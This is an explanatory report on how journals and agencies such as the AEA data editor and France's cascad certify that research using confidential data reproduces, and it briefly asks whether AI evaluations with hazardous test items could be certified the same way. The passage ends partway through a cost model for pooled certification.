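# Certifying that research on confidential data reproduces, and whether AI evaluations with hazardous test items can be certified the same way

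## What does it mean for a result to reproduce, and why do confidential data make it hard to show?

A published result reproduces when someone reruns the authors' code on the same data and gets the reported numbers. Much research in economics, finance and health relies on data that the law or a contract keeps from most readers, such as tax returns, hospital records or a company's sales. Some journals, conferences and certification agencies therefore find someone who has access, ask them to run the code, and tell readers whether it produced the reported numbers.

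*Dividend Taxes and the Allocation of Capital* (Boissel and Matray, 2022) went through such a check. It studied a 2013 reform in which France raised the tax on dividends from 15.5% to 46% for the owner-managers of one legal type of company but not another. The paper compared the two types before and after the reform, using tax files with balance sheets and income statements for every French firm. It reported that companies facing the higher tax cut their dividends and increased investment by about 0.9 percentage points of capital, or 15% above the earlier average. A referee who doubted that number could not open the files without first getting a research project approved.

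The *American Economic Review* published the paper in September 2022, after someone independent had run the code and obtained the published results. In July 2023 the journal published a retraction. Bach, Bozio and colleagues (2023) had found two errors in the code, which they described in *Dividend Taxes and the Allocation of Capital*, a comment with the same title as the paper. The first was a line that altered coefficients in the main graph on investment. Matray and Boissel acknowledged in *Retraction* that it changed two of them by a factor of 1.8. They called the error unintentional and could not trace its origin, because for long periods they had been unable to reach the remote servers that held the code. The second error was a control variable that was labelled as growth in firm size but measured past investment, when investment was what the study set out to explain.

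When Bach and colleagues undid the alteration, they found that the two groups of firms had already been moving apart before the tax changed, which undermines the comparison. When they also dropped the faulty control, they found no clear sign that investment rose. But Matray maintains that neither alteration changed the paper's basic conclusions and that the decision to retract was not his, according to Retraction Watch's *Econ study retracted after researchers find ‘undocumented alterations in the code’* (2023).

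### Reproducibility and replication

The results reproduced, but the paper still did not hold up. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility from replicability. Reproducibility is "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", with the same code, methods, computational steps and conditions of analysis. Replicability is "obtaining consistent results across studies aimed at answering the same scientific question", where each study has collected its own data. A rerun is a single execution of the original code on the original data by someone other than the authors.

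Running Boissel and Matray's code on the French tax files tests reproducibility. To attempt a replication, a researcher would ask the same kind of question using other data, as Yagan (2015) did for the 2003 US dividend tax cut in *Replication data for: Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy*. Boissel and Matray cite that work as evidence that the US reform left average investment unchanged. Their own finding differs, but that alone doesn't show that either is wrong, because France raised its tax and firms need not respond equally and oppositely to a rise and a cut. A failed rerun is much easier to interpret, because it means something is missing or broken in the code, the data or the computer set-up.

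Bach and colleagues kept the same data but changed the analysis. McGrail, in *Reproducibility, Confidentiality, and Open Data Mandates*, calls a result robust if it holds up under such a change. According to Bach and colleagues, the French result was reproducible but not robust.

Not everyone uses the words this way. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, adopted nearly the opposite convention. It used "replicability" for reusing the authors' materials and "reproducibility" for building new ones. Matray and Boissel also used "replicated" in their notice to mean "rerun".

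Vilhuber (2023), in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, concedes that a rerun adds less to knowledge than a replication does. Lars Vilhuber is data editor of the American Economic Association, which publishes the *Review*; a data editor enforces a journal's rules on data and code and oversees its reruns. He values a rerun that reproduces every table mostly because it shows that the authors have handed over everything a reader needs. It makes sense to spend months varying the data or the method only after that has been shown.

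### What authors publish when they cannot publish the data

Restricted data are data that only approved people may use, for legal, contractual or safety reasons. Medical records and tax files are obvious examples. Vilhuber (2026), in *Reproducibility when data are confidential*, warns economists about less obvious ones, including copyrighted material and data covered by an old agreement that the researcher has forgotten signing. Researchers often cannot decide for themselves whether to share the data. McGrail points out that researchers do not own the health and administrative records they study, so they cannot deposit them in an open archive, even though one such source may support hundreds of projects a year.

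Many of these records sit in a secure data centre, where approved researchers analyse restricted data. Researchers propose a project and work on the centre's own machines, on site or remotely, and staff must check any output, such as a table, before it leaves. The French centre, CASD, hosts data from 378 sources and serves 742 institutions, according to Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*. The Bank of Portugal's data laboratory is stricter. According to *Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023), outside researchers write their scripts on a deliberately distorted copy of the data, and the bank's staff then run those scripts on the originals.

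The public gets a replication package, which contains the code, the documentation and, where the rules allow, the data. Vilhuber's model package for a paper from a US government data centre contains all the code, including the part that can run only inside the centre. It also contains all the public data but none of the confidential files. Bach and colleagues similarly deposited program code and named the French tax authorities as the source of the data.

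Even code can reveal confidential information. Some variable names in US tax databases are confidential, and the random number an author used to scramble people's identities may be too. Vilhuber advises moving such details into a small separate file, withholding that file, and publishing a template with blanks that the next person with access can fill in to run the program.

The package comes with a data availability statement, which tells an independent researcher how to get the same data. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* asks for the conditions of access and how much money and time access is expected to take. It asks for the statement even from authors who publish all their data. One of Vilhuber's sample statements directs the reader to the Census Bureau's application procedure and lists the datasets and years to request, the original project number,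 and the ten-year limit on how long the project's files will be kept. Vilhuber tells authors to describe separately how they got the data and how someone else could get them today, because the two routes may differ.

### Confidential data and exclusive data

Confidential data can still be open to many researchers. Vilhuber thinks the main confusion in the debate is the assumption that nobody else can check them. In October 2021, 1,042 researchers were working on active projects with Census Bureau data in the US federal centres. CASD had 937 approved projects. Only a handful of researchers have ever worked with eBay's transaction records, and of these three sources only eBay's comes close to being exclusive, meaning that only a single researcher or team can use it. How easily a result can be checked depends on how many other people could get access to the data and how long it would take them.

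Bach and colleagues, for example, had access to the same French tax files through CASD, under a project on capital tax reforms, so they could work on what they called "identical data". Without that access, they could still have read the suspicious line of code, but they could not have shown how the graph changed when that line was removed.

Company data are more often the problem. The finance scholar Michael Stutzer, in a letter published in *The authors of research papers have no obligation to share their data* (2023), complains that finance journals favour papers with a unique dataset from a firm, and that the firm often makes the researcher promise not to show the data to anyone, including referees. The American Economic Association says in its *AEA Data and Code Policies and Guidance* that it will publish a paper only if access to the data and code is "nonexclusive to the authors". This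 rule excludes such agreements but allows confidential data.

Access also changes over time. The property company Zillow used to give academics its records of house sales for free, and dozens of researchers used them, but it stopped taking applications in July 2021. French customs records, by contrast, became easier to get. One author had obtained them by private arrangement with the customs agency, but by the time his paper reached Vilhuber's team, CASD offered them to any approved researcher. CASD's extract differed slightly from the author's, so the planned rerun became a replication and robustness exercise, which the author reported in an appendix.

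### The threat of entry

Vilhuber uses an idea from the economics of competition to explain why the number of possible checkers matters. A firm without rivals may still behave as if it had some if a rival could enter its market. In research, the potential rival is another scholar who can get the same data and run the same code. Authors who believe such a scholar could check their results have a reason to make sure their package works, so most of the time no one needs to carry out the check. If nobody else can ever get the data, authors lose that reason.

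Vilhuber leaves open how many potential entrants this takes, but suggests as a hypothesis that one other researcher may be enough, if that person is independent and unbiased. A journal can supply that person by having its data editor arrange a rerun before publication. For a paper on eBay, Vilhuber's team signed a non-disclosure agreement and got its own unrestricted access to the data, though he cannot say whether anyone will get such access again. Software and computing can also be barriers to entry. Some programs need expensive software, and one author's code needed 20,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour).

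Vilhuber makes this argument informally, without a model or a measurement of whether authors take more care when more people could check them. The French case fits the argument only partly. Other researchers could get the tax files and the code was going to be public, yet the faults still occurred. If they were honest mistakes, it is hard to see how fear of discovery would have prevented them. The one independent rerun before publication did not catch them, because a verifier compares the regenerated figures with those in the manuscript, and here both came from the same altered code.

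Only a further entrant with a stake in the question exposed the problem. Bach and colleagues had a working paper on related reforms that found no effect, which Matray raised as a possible conflict of interest. It may have been one, but a rival is also the most likely person to read someone else's code line by line. One independent person may well be enough to establish that the numbers come from the code. It is harder to establish whether the code does what the paper claims, and for that it seems useful to have many possible entrants who know the subject.

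### From availability on request to reruns

Journals commonly used to require only that authors make data and code available on request, which let authors decide whether to share them. According to the Conversable Economist's *The reproducibility challenge with economic data* (2021), economists in the 1980s and earlier often did not keep their data or code once they moved on to other topics. When data are restricted, even a willing author may have no right to share them. The American Economic Association now generally rejects "upon request" wherever the authors themselves would have to approve the request.

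Asking authors to post their files, without anyone checking them, also proved too weak. Pérignon, who co-founded the French certification agency cascad, cites studies in economics and finance in which 14% to 52% of reruns succeeded. The failures were mainly due to bugs and missing code, data or information. He uses these results as evidence against both requests and unchecked posting, so they do not show how badly requests did on their own.

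In July 2019, the association replaced its 2005 data policy and began running authors' code itself. It has since reviewed around 3,000 articles and run the code for about two thirds of them, according to Vilhuber (2026), *Reproducibility and transparency in academia, and implications for statistical agencies*. Authors with confidential data used to be exempt from the policy. Now they must meet every requirement except publishing the data, and the data editor will usually try to get access to the data or find someone who can. Vilhuber reasons that publishing materials provides transparency and that rerunning them compensates for a lack of trust.

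Tests of AI models can pose the same difficulty more severely. A hazardous test item is an evaluation question, answer or task whose publication could help someone cause serious harm, such as a detailed question about making a pathogen more contagious, together with its correct answer. Their holders have good reason to keep such items secret, so readers cannot check the reported score. Could an independent person with access rerun the evaluation and certify the score, as verifiers now do for papers that use tax records? How much would that certificate prove?

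## How do journals check a paper whose data they cannot publish?

Vilhuber and a team of students at Cornell University check the data and code for every journal of the American Economic Association (AEA). When authors cannot publish their data, the team tries to get the data privately, runs the code and then deletes the data. If it cannot get the data, it looks for an outsider who already has access to run the code. If neither works, the journal may publish the paper anyway, even though nobody except the authors has run the code on the real data.

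Suppose an economist writes a paper on wages using a payroll company's records, which she may analyse but not publish. Under the American Economic Association's current policy, dated February 2026, she must tell the journal about this restriction when she first submits the paper. She must keep the data and code for at least five years after publication and give reasonable help to anyone who has questions or tries to replicate the work. Her public code must include the programs that turned the company's raw records into the dataset she analysed, even though most readers will never be able to run them.

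Vilhuber's office gets the paper once the journal has accepted it on condition that it passes the remaining checks. The American Economic Association tells authors to prepare by splitting their working folder into two archives, one with the code and any public data and the other with the confidential data. Authors then unpack both into an empty folder to check that the archives together contain everything the code needs. They deposit the first archive in the association's public repository and keep the second in secure storage. They have to keep the confidential archive even if they can never show it to anyone, because they may have to answer questions about it years later.

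She also fills in a form saying whether the data editor could have a private copy of the data. The staff try to get the data by following her README, the file that explains how to obtain it and run the code. If they fail because the instructions are unclear, Vilhuber sends the instructions back to the author to rewrite. If they fail for lack of time or money, or because the contract is too complicated, the office may turn to an outsider.

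### Getting the data

The simplest route is for the author to share the data with the journal, if her data use agreement, the contract that sets out what she can do with the data, allows it. Some agreements limit the data to her research group, but she may be able to add the journal's data editor to the group until the check is over. *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process*, a November 2023 post by the AEA Data Editor, offers the rule of thumb that if the contract would let a co-author's new research assistant see the data, it probably lets a journal's verifier see them too.

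If the contract does not seem to allow this, she can ask the company for permission. The AEA Data Editor supplies a sample request letter assuring the company that he will not publish the data and will delete them after the check.

The AEA Data Editor's *Using Restricted-Access Data* describes how the office then handles the data. A staff member sends the author an upload link and copies the uploaded files to a single restricted drive. The team runs the code only there, so that the editor can keep track of the data. Staff must also make sure that no confidential file ends up in the system where they store the code and their reports. They keep the data while the author makes revisions, because a revision may require another run. Before the paper moves on to publication, they delete the files, check that no copy remains on a separate computing cluster, and email the author to confirm the deletion,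 but they keep the signed agreement.

A non-disclosure agreement is usually stricter, and an author who has signed one can rarely share the data on her own. But the data editor can sign the same agreement, or a similar one, with the company. Vilhuber is an employee of Cornell, not of the association, so Cornell's rules govern what he can sign. Cornell's standard form is the fastest option, and changes to it may need approval from the university's office for sponsored research.

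The eBay paper had this kind of agreement, which its authors helped arrange by putting Vilhuber in touch with the company. In 2021 the office signed non-disclosure or data use agreements for 48 manuscripts.

Sometimes it is easier to run the code where the data are held. The office has had accounts on authorised computers at the University of California San Diego, Harvard Business School and Uppsala University, among others. Those machines may also have processing power or licensed software that Vilhuber's team lacks.

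In other cases the data's owner accepts applications from any qualified researcher, and the data editor can apply too. This takes longer than getting a copy from the author, but it also tests whether a reader could get the data the same way. Zillow used to run such a programme. A researcher's university signed an agreement, and the company reviewed applications once a quarter. After Zillow closed the programme, researchers with existing contracts could continue their approved projects, but newcomers could no longer check even published papers. Vilhuber suggests that checking a paper soon after the research is done offers some protection against this. The protection is limited, because readers cannot repeat the check after access closes.

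An application can also succeed without leading to a check. For a paper using Swedish prison records, the authors arranged for Vilhuber to work on a remote server in Sweden, but he had to be in Europe to use it. He planned to do so during a trip that he had to cancel because of the Omicron wave of COVID-19. Vilhuber says his team did prove that access was feasible, which is useful to know because thousands of researchers could in principle get the same records. But that does not show whether the code produces the paper's tables.

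The AEA Data Editor reported in November 2023 that, over the previous twelve months, authors had told the office 112 times that they might be able to provide private access to data. The office pursued 86 of those offers after considering the conditions, the cost and its own resources. It also asked data owners directly in 22 cases, some of which overlapped with the 86. It reached an agreement and got the data in 84 cases, which is between 78% and 98% of its attempts, depending on the overlap.

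The success rate for all papers with restricted data is probably lower, because the figures exclude papers whose authors could not offer access and for which the office did not request it. The figures also count access rather than completed reruns, and the Swedish case shows that the two can differ.

### Sending the paper to an outsider

Some data are unavailable to a team in the United States. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that many American economists use, requires universities outside the European Union to sign several legal agreements. As of February 2022, Cornell had been unable to agree to them for more than a year. Even if Cornell had signed, users outside Europe get only a 95% sample, so the team's data would have differed slightly from a European author's. The obvious solution is to ask someone in Europe to run the code.

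The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires that the outside verifier already have access to the data, not work for the association's editorial offices and not have been involved in the research project. The verifier must also disclose any conflicts of interest and promise to work at arm's length from the author.

The author first gives the data editor a complete archive, ready to publish except for the confidential data, and the editor checks it. The outsider downloads the editor's copy and takes no code or instructions directly from the author. The outsider then confirms that they have every confidential file the README describes, and considers whether someone unfamiliar with the data could find and obtain it from the README alone. Finally, they run the code against a checklist, with only the README for guidance, and send the data editor a written report.

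Without the ban on getting code from the author, the check could easily pass a package that does not work. If one program were missing from the archive and the author emailed it over, the outsider might reproduce every table, but readers would still get the incomplete archive. A phone call about which file to run first would cause the same problem, because a reader in ten years' time will not be able to call the author.

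Some contact is unavoidable because the author may have to help the outsider get access to the data. The protocol allows this but requires the outsider to report any interaction with the author during the exercise, including help and clarifications. The editor can then judge whether the package worked without assistance.

The person who checks a paper is not always fully independent of its author. For a paper on Mississippi prisons, Vilhuber's team worked with a graduate student who had access to the data through the author. Vilhuber concedes that this was slightly less independent than using someone with separate access. The student could still run the code and confirm the results, and the check led to minor corrections. But someone who depends on an author for data may be reluctant to report a serious problem. Staff at the agency that holds the data face less of that pressure. For a paper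 using confidential location data from a US survey of young people, both an employee of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Vilhuber's own team ran the code.

The office also has to combine the outsider's work with its own. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Requesting External Reports*, a research assistant first writes a preliminary report. Some requests for an external report go to cascad, which can get into the French secure data centre quickly, and others go to individual researchers. The outsider receives the manuscript and a link to the package. When the external report comes back, the staff add its bugs and discrepancies to the author's list of required fixes and attach the whole report to their own.

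The office does not name these people. This presumably makes them easier to recruit, since a young economist may not want a senior colleague to know who found the mistakes. But it also means that readers cannot judge whether the person was competent and independent. This report uses "reproducibility certificate" to mean a public statement from a named verifier, so an anonymous report to an editor does not count, even if the person who wrote it did the same work.

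Outside checks are also rare. From December 2020 through December 2021, the office ran reproducibility checks for 415 manuscripts and sent 11, or just under 3%, to third parties. Confidential data were not always the reason, because sometimes the outsider has better software. For one paper on corporate ownership, both the author and Cornell subscribed to the same financial data service, but Cornell's subscription did not cover the programming interface the author had used. The office found someone whose subscription did, and the package reproduced perfectly. Vilhuber (2025), in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, put the number of outside checks at about a dozen a year, so the practice does not seem to have grown much.

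One reason may be that people mostly do this work as a favour. The office has run pilot projects with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the World Bank and the German employment research institute IAB, whose staff can run code on the data these institutions hold. Academics may be willing to volunteer their time, but government agencies cannot always let their staff do so.

### When nobody can get access

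If every route fails, the journal's editor decides whether to publish. The AEA Data Editor thinks the process "must be allowed to fail", because some interesting research uses data that nobody can share. While writing the November 2023 post, he learned that one of his negotiations would probably fail because the data's owner would not grant an exception. He expected the journal to publish the paper anyway.

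Company data can be hard to reconcile with the association's rule that access must not be exclusive to a paper's authors, because access often depends on a personal relationship between a researcher and someone at the firm. According to the post, the only accurate access instruction in some of these cases is "this will not work for anybody else". Such a paper can meet the policy's documentation requirement, but it is hard to see how it meets the requirement for non-exclusive access. It also faces no threat that another researcher will get the data and check its results.

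In his 2025 talk, Vilhuber said there were no exceptions to the policy but acknowledged a grey zone. Researchers cannot control what happens to data that belong to someone else, and a contract may even forbid them to name the company. But he insists that authors always describe how they got access to the data and how they processed them, with parts of the code blacked out if necessary. Under the American Economic Association's policy, the editors can modify a requirement in rare cases, but the author must still tell the data editor where the data came from. The article's acknowledgements mention the modification.

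The README must list whatever is missing from the package, explain why, and describe how to get the data if there is a way. However, the policy does not require the journal to tell readers whether anyone reran the code on the confidential files. Vilhuber describes a public note about a successful check as a way to save other people from repeating it. Without such a note, a reader of two papers with similar READMEs might not know that the office had reproduced every table in one and had never seen the data for the other.

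### How other journals handle it

The Econometric Society, which publishes *Econometrica*, is stricter at submission. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, authors who cannot publish their data must request an exemption when they first submit the paper, even if the restriction affects only a small part of the data. A co-editor decides before the paper goes to referees. If the co-editor refuses and the authors do not agree to publish the data, the journal rejects the paper and keeps the submission fee. Authors cannot get an exemption to save the data for their own future papers. Those who use a commercial dataset may need a letter from the seller confirming that it will archive the data and let others get the data by the same procedure.

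Deciding early helps because an editor will find it hard to turn a paper down over its data after spending two years on it. Rejection does little harm to anyone when a co-editor has only just received the paper.

A paper that is exempt from publishing its data is still checked. The society prefers authors to give its team temporary access to the real data, or to arrange for the data's owner to run the code. Authors may also use a certification agency if the data editor agrees, but the society will not pay for it. When none of this is possible, they can supply artificial data, either by generating it from the paper's economic model or by scrambling the original records to hide identities while keeping the data's general features.

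A run on artificial data shows that the package is complete and that the code produces every table and graph without crashing. It cannot show that the published numbers are right, because artificial data produce different numbers. The society acknowledges this limit and describes its certification as stronger when the team has used the real data.

The AEA does not require artificial data, although the *Journal of Financial Economics* and a few others do. Vilhuber regards artificial data as a fallback. They seem worth having, since they let later researchers test and adapt the code before spending months applying for the real data. But a journal might mistake a successful run on artificial data for a successful reproduction. If the wage paper contained a coefficient typed in by hand, running its code on scrambled payroll records would produce a different number, but the checker would have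 no reason to be suspicious because the results would not be expected to match.

In 2015, the *American Journal of Political Science* arranged for the Odum Institute, a social science centre with a data archive at the University of North Carolina, to rerun the analyses in accepted papers before publication. The journal therefore did not have to build its own team of checkers or find a new volunteer for each paper.

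### Who does the work, and who pays

By June 2026 the American Economic Association's Data Editor had received about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports on them. Each round of checking produces one report, and most papers need no more than two rounds. The editor's office handles about 400 articles a year. Papers from the association's annual conference volume, which account for 573 of the reports, get only a cursory review.

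The total for reports may be unreliable. In April 2025 Vilhuber gave totals of 2,389 manuscripts and 4,440 reports. The office cannot have taken on another 400 manuscripts and written only 30 more reports, so it must have changed how it counted or failed to update one of the numbers.

The number of these papers that use restricted data is less clear. The 48 agreements of 2021 amount to about 12% of the manuscripts checked in roughly the same period, but this leaves out data that the team could obtain without signing anything. If each of the 112 offers of private access in the 2023 figures concerned a different paper, they would cover more than a quarter of a typical year's articles. Vilhuber more recently estimated that the office has run the code for about two thirds of all articles, but this estimate does not separate those with restricted data from the rest.

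*Process Data from Reproducibility Service* (Vilhuber 2025) describes the office's log, which has fields for the type of access restriction, any agreement the editor signed, whether the paper needed an outside check, and why a result did not fully reproduce. The office makes an anonymised version available, so another researcher could try to work out how often restricted data lead to an incomplete check. The log for December 2024 to November 2025 covers 552 manuscripts, more than the usual 400 or so, perhaps because it includes papers that got only the cursory review.

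Undergraduates do almost all the reruns. The office has employed 201 of them so far. Most were from Cornell, and some had no connection to economics. It recruits a new group every four months and gives them about 20 hours of training, since few have learned to run other people's code or write a neutral report about it. The lab had 56 members over the year to November 2025. The Econometric Society uses advanced PhD students instead and aims to give authors a result within two weeks, although incomplete packages and long computations take longer.

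Undergraduates can do this work because the task is narrow. They follow the README, run the programs and compare the output with the paper, without having to decide whether the economics makes sense. It is much less clear that they could negotiate with a company's lawyers, and Vilhuber and his senior staff do most of that work for papers with restricted data. Large packages and unusual software add to the load. In 2021, 3% of the packages the team assessed were bigger than 20 gigabytes, and even at Cornell the team regularly lacks a software licence it needs for a full check.

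The association's budget pays the undergraduates and the full-time assistants who work there before starting a doctorate. It also covers graduate students' stipends and health insurance, while Cornell waives their tuition and provides all the computing time. Vilhuber also organises an unfunded monthly meeting where about ten data editors from different journals agree on common procedures.

The AEA Data Editor expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years. Papers with restricted data seem likely to be affected first. In its 2023 figures, the office declined to pursue 26 of the 112 offers of private access, and cost and available resources were among the considerations. An editor with less money could keep running the packages that arrive complete and give up on those that require months of correspondence to get access to the data.

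## How does cascad certify results from data held in a secure centre?

When the American Economic Association's data editor cannot get the data a paper uses, he has to find someone who can. France has a permanent agency for this, the Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data (cascad), whose staff can work inside the secure data centre CASD. They rerun the author's code on the confidential files and compare the output with the paper's results. If the two match, the author gets a reproducibility certificate to show journals and readers.

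Christophe Pérignon of the business school HEC Paris and Christophe Hurlin of the University of Orléans founded cascad, a non-profit laboratory, in 2019. The French National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS) and several universities and research institutions fund it. A group of academics oversees its staff of full-time engineers and part-time graduate students.

The founders previously ran RunMyCode, a website where authors in economics and management posted their code and data. Pérignon recalls that authors often left out something essential because of copyright, a non-disclosure agreement or privacy. Even when everything was there, other researchers regularly struggled to run the code. That experience led him and Hurlin to set up cascad.

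### Why referees could not do it

Gadouche (2019), in *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)*, explains that a journal's referee who wanted to check a paper based on CASD's data would first have needed approval from the Comité du Secret Statistique, which examines requests to use confidential official records, and would then have had to travel to CASD's premises to enrol. Gadouche, who directs CASD, writes that no referee had ever had the time or resources for this. Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon (2022), in *The Economics of Research Reproducibility*, put the approval alone at three to six months and add that some files, such as tax records, were open only to users based in France. CASD's staff review many results before they leave the centre, but only to make sure that nobody can identify a person or a company from them.

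*Certify reproducibility with confidential data*, a short article in *Science* by Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues (July 2019), proposed having a specialised agency certify that a researcher's code and data produce the results in the paper. The organisations that produce the data would accredit the agency. Pérignon said at the time, in HEC Paris' launch statement, *Launch of the world’s first public laboratory dedicated to certifying the reproducibility*, that the next step was to convince researchers and journals. The statement named trust as the biggest challenge, since the agency needs data producers to give it access and journals to believe its certificates.

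A third-party verifier cannot check a result if the data's owner refuses to cooperate. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*, a conference paper on the French scheme, cites a 2020 study in *The Lancet* on chloroquine and deaths from COVID-19. After the study was published, its authors arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere, which held the data, would not transfer the full dataset to the reviewers. The authors asked for a retraction two weeks after publication. CASD and cascad secured the support of the committee and the data producers before they began a one-year pilot in April 2019.

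### From submission to certificate

The author sends cascad the paper, the code and a README. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, the README must name the CASD datasets, the software and every library with its version. The author must also comment the code and either use the same variable names in the code and the paper or supply a glossary. In its *Guidelines for authors* (2019), cascad also asks how much memory and time the programs need and in what order to run them. If the code produces more results than the paper reports, the author must say where to find the ones that need certifying.

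Researchers using CASD cannot reach the internet from their workspace, copy text out of it or bring in an executable program, according to its handbook, the *Guide utilisateur* (2026). If the same rules apply to reviewers, they cannot download a missing software library. Pérignon says that, apart from getting access to restricted data, rebuilding the authors' computing environment is the most difficult and time-consuming task.

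Certification also requires permission from whoever controls access to the data, usually the Comité du Secret Statistique. The reviewer is a cascad staff member accredited by the committee. For the review, CASD sets up a virtual machine (a simulated computer on its own servers) and loads it with the author's code and a copy of the same raw data. The reviewer can use the machine only during the certification.

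CASD says it keeps this machine separate from the author's workspace for security, but the separation also makes the test stricter. After years of work, an author's folder may contain files that she edited by hand or produced with a program she has since deleted. Her code might run only where those files exist. On a new machine, it has to rebuild everything from the raw data.

The reviewer then compares the new output with the manuscript, checking each number in the tables and the level, shape and position of each curve in the figures. Finding the right number can take a while, because a lot of code still prints its results in a long log instead of finished tables.

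After the review, CASD closes the machine and keeps an encrypted copy of the programs and data for five years. If someone later disputes a result, the archive should show exactly what the reviewer ran. It contains only the version of the code that the author submitted, so it would be less useful for finding out when an error was introduced. Matray and Boissel could not find this out for their retracted paper on dividend taxes.

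The author receives the certificate, and cascad puts the code and the paper on Zenodo, a public research archive, unless the author objects. Under the more restrictive 2019 guidelines, cascad uploaded the material and the certificate only if the author agreed and the results reproduced accurately enough. A public collection built under those rules contains only successes, so readers can't use it to calculate how often certification fails.

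### The certificate for Hombert and Matray

One of the first papers to go through this process was *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* by Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray. It follows the wages of skilled French workers who took their first job in the technology sector around the boom of the late 1990s. Matray also co-wrote the retracted paper on dividend taxes, which this certificate does not cover.

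cascad's *Reproducibility Certificate* (2019) is dated 11 November 2019 and is very short. It confirms that the paper's results satisfy cascad's own policy and gives them a rating of RRR, which it labels "Perfectly reproducible". It lists Tables 1 to 12 and Figures 1 to 4 as the results reviewed. Under major concerns it has "None", and under minor concerns it mentions "a few minor discrepancies (mainly rounding errors)".

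The certificate does not name the reviewer, so a reader has to trust the agency. It does not define the rating scale either. *Research Reproducibility with Confidential Data*, an early outline of the scheme by Gadouche, Hurlin and colleagues, describes RRR as the highest possible rating. It also describes two people doing the evaluation together, a specialist in the author's software and an editor from the author's field. CASD's page on the service mentions only the accredited reviewer.

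The 24-page *Execution Report* from cascad describes what the reviewer did. The paper drew on six datasets, including social security and tax filings. The reviewer ran five programs to extract the raw data, a sixth to assemble them and a seventh to produce the tables and figures. The project needed 233 gigabytes, more than the machine's drive had free, and the last program crashed until the reviewer entered one extra command to set up a statistical package. The reviewer did not attribute either problem to the paper's code.

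Most of the report consists of the authors' tables and figures next to the reproduced ones, with orange boxes around numbers that differ. Five of the twelve tables contain such differences. The report calls them minor and attributes most to rounding, but doesn't explain the rest. They may well be harmless, but someone who reads only "Perfectly reproducible" would not expect any differences.

cascad's *Reproducibility Certificate* (November 2021) gave the same RRR rating to the finance paper *Non-Standard Errors*, which did not use CASD's data. This time the reviewer reproduced every table and figure "with perfect accuracy". The top grade therefore covers both exact and near matches, and readers have to check the comments to tell which one a paper achieved.

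The second certificate also raises a question about independence. Pérignon and Hurlin later wrote a paper with eight of the nine authors named on the certificate, and during 2021 cascad was testing the code of 168 research teams from the same project. The certificate has no conflict-of-interest statement, which the American Economic Association's protocol requires from its outside verifiers. The risk seems small here, because a single script generated all the results and the report prints both versions for anyone to compare. It would be larger for a paper on confidential data, where readers cannot run the script and someone has to decide whether a difference is minor.

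### Certificates for authors and reports for journals

Hombert and Matray's paper was still a working paper when cascad certified it. An author can request a certificate at any time and send it to a journal with the manuscript. Pérignon gives several reasons to do this early. Authors often find mistakes while preparing the files, and mistakes are easy to correct before publication. An outsider will also notice steps that the authors know by heart and forgot to write down. A researcher whose co-author did all the programming gets some reassurance that the programs work.

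Pérignon acknowledges that the analysis, code and data usually change a lot while a paper is under review, so even if the paper has an early certificate, the journal still needs its own check before publication. That check should be quicker if most of the package already works. Readers also cannot assume that a 2019 certificate covers the final tables of an article published years later.

When a journal asks for the check, cascad writes a report for the journal's data editor, who decides whether to accept the package or send it back for another round. Pérignon thinks it is important that the editor decides, because an outside agency may not know the standards of a particular field. When an author asks for a certificate, no journal is involved and cascad applies its own policy. In either case, cascad promises its best efforts but accepts no liability for damages if the research turns out not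 to be reproducible.

By 2024 cascad had done about 80 verifications for the 11 journals of the American Economic Association and the Royal Economic Society, including 21 for the American association in 2020. The American association first approached cascad about a paper that used restricted French data. Many of the later papers used data their authors could share, so the total does not show how often cascad has solved an access problem.

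Other organisations issue similar statements with less separation between the author and the verifier. A unit in the World Bank's Development Impact Department checks papers by the bank's own researchers, including one by Liu, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*. Liu, Yu and Wang could not share some of their restricted data, so the reviewers held a virtual meeting and checked the results in the authors' online workspace, as San Martin (2025) reports in the verification report, *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*. The code takes about 24 hours to run, so the reviewers presumably did not watch all of it, and they finished the check from outputs and logs they received afterwards. The report is more specific than cascad's certificate because it gives a separate verdict for every table and figure and comes with a digital fingerprint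 of each data file, so anyone who later gets the data can tell whether they have the same version. In CODECHECK, a simpler scheme, someone other than the author runs the code and issues a certificate if it reproduces the results. 4TU.ResearchData, a Dutch research archive, uses CODECHECK with checkers at the Delft University of Technology, who may contact the author to resolve problems. The archive adds a "Code Works" badge to the publication's page but warns that the check does not cover scientific correctness. Three software publications had passed by June 2025.

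### Prices and take-up

Certification was free at first. CASD and cascad covered the cost during the pilot, with a limit of one request per project, and cascad still did not charge users in January 2022. On 31 March 2025 CASD announced that the two organisations had published new terms, which presumably set the prices listed on its website in January 2026. The author pays cascad €500 for each certification. CASD covers the cost of the secure environment for a project's first certification and charges €2,000 for each later one. The process takes 15 to 30 days.

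A first certificate costs €500 and a second one on the same project costs €2,500. This could discourage authors from certifying a working paper early, because certifying a revised analysis for a journal would apparently count as a second certification. For comparison, Gadouche wrote in 2019 that CASD charged its users a little over €1,000 a year on average.

CASD hosted more than 30 certifications in the six years from the start of the pilot to March 2025, or about five a year. Colliard and colleagues searched Google Scholar for articles that acknowledged using CASD's data and found 134 from 2016 to 2020, or about 27 a year. The periods differ, and CASD has probably become busier since, but most papers based on its data seem never to get a certificate.

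The same search is the basis of the founders' main argument for a single agency. The 134 articles appeared in 91 journals, an average of fewer than two per journal over five years. If each journal checked its own papers, 91 editors would need the same accreditation to see the same files. An agency that is already accredited can check papers for all the journals.

### What pooling saves

Colliard and colleagues turned this argument into a cost model, using cascad's own accounts for most of the inputs. Hurlin and Pérignon disclose in the paper that they founded the agency. The model adds up three kinds of cost:

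total cost = fixed cost + papers × (labour + computing) + restricted datasets × cost of access

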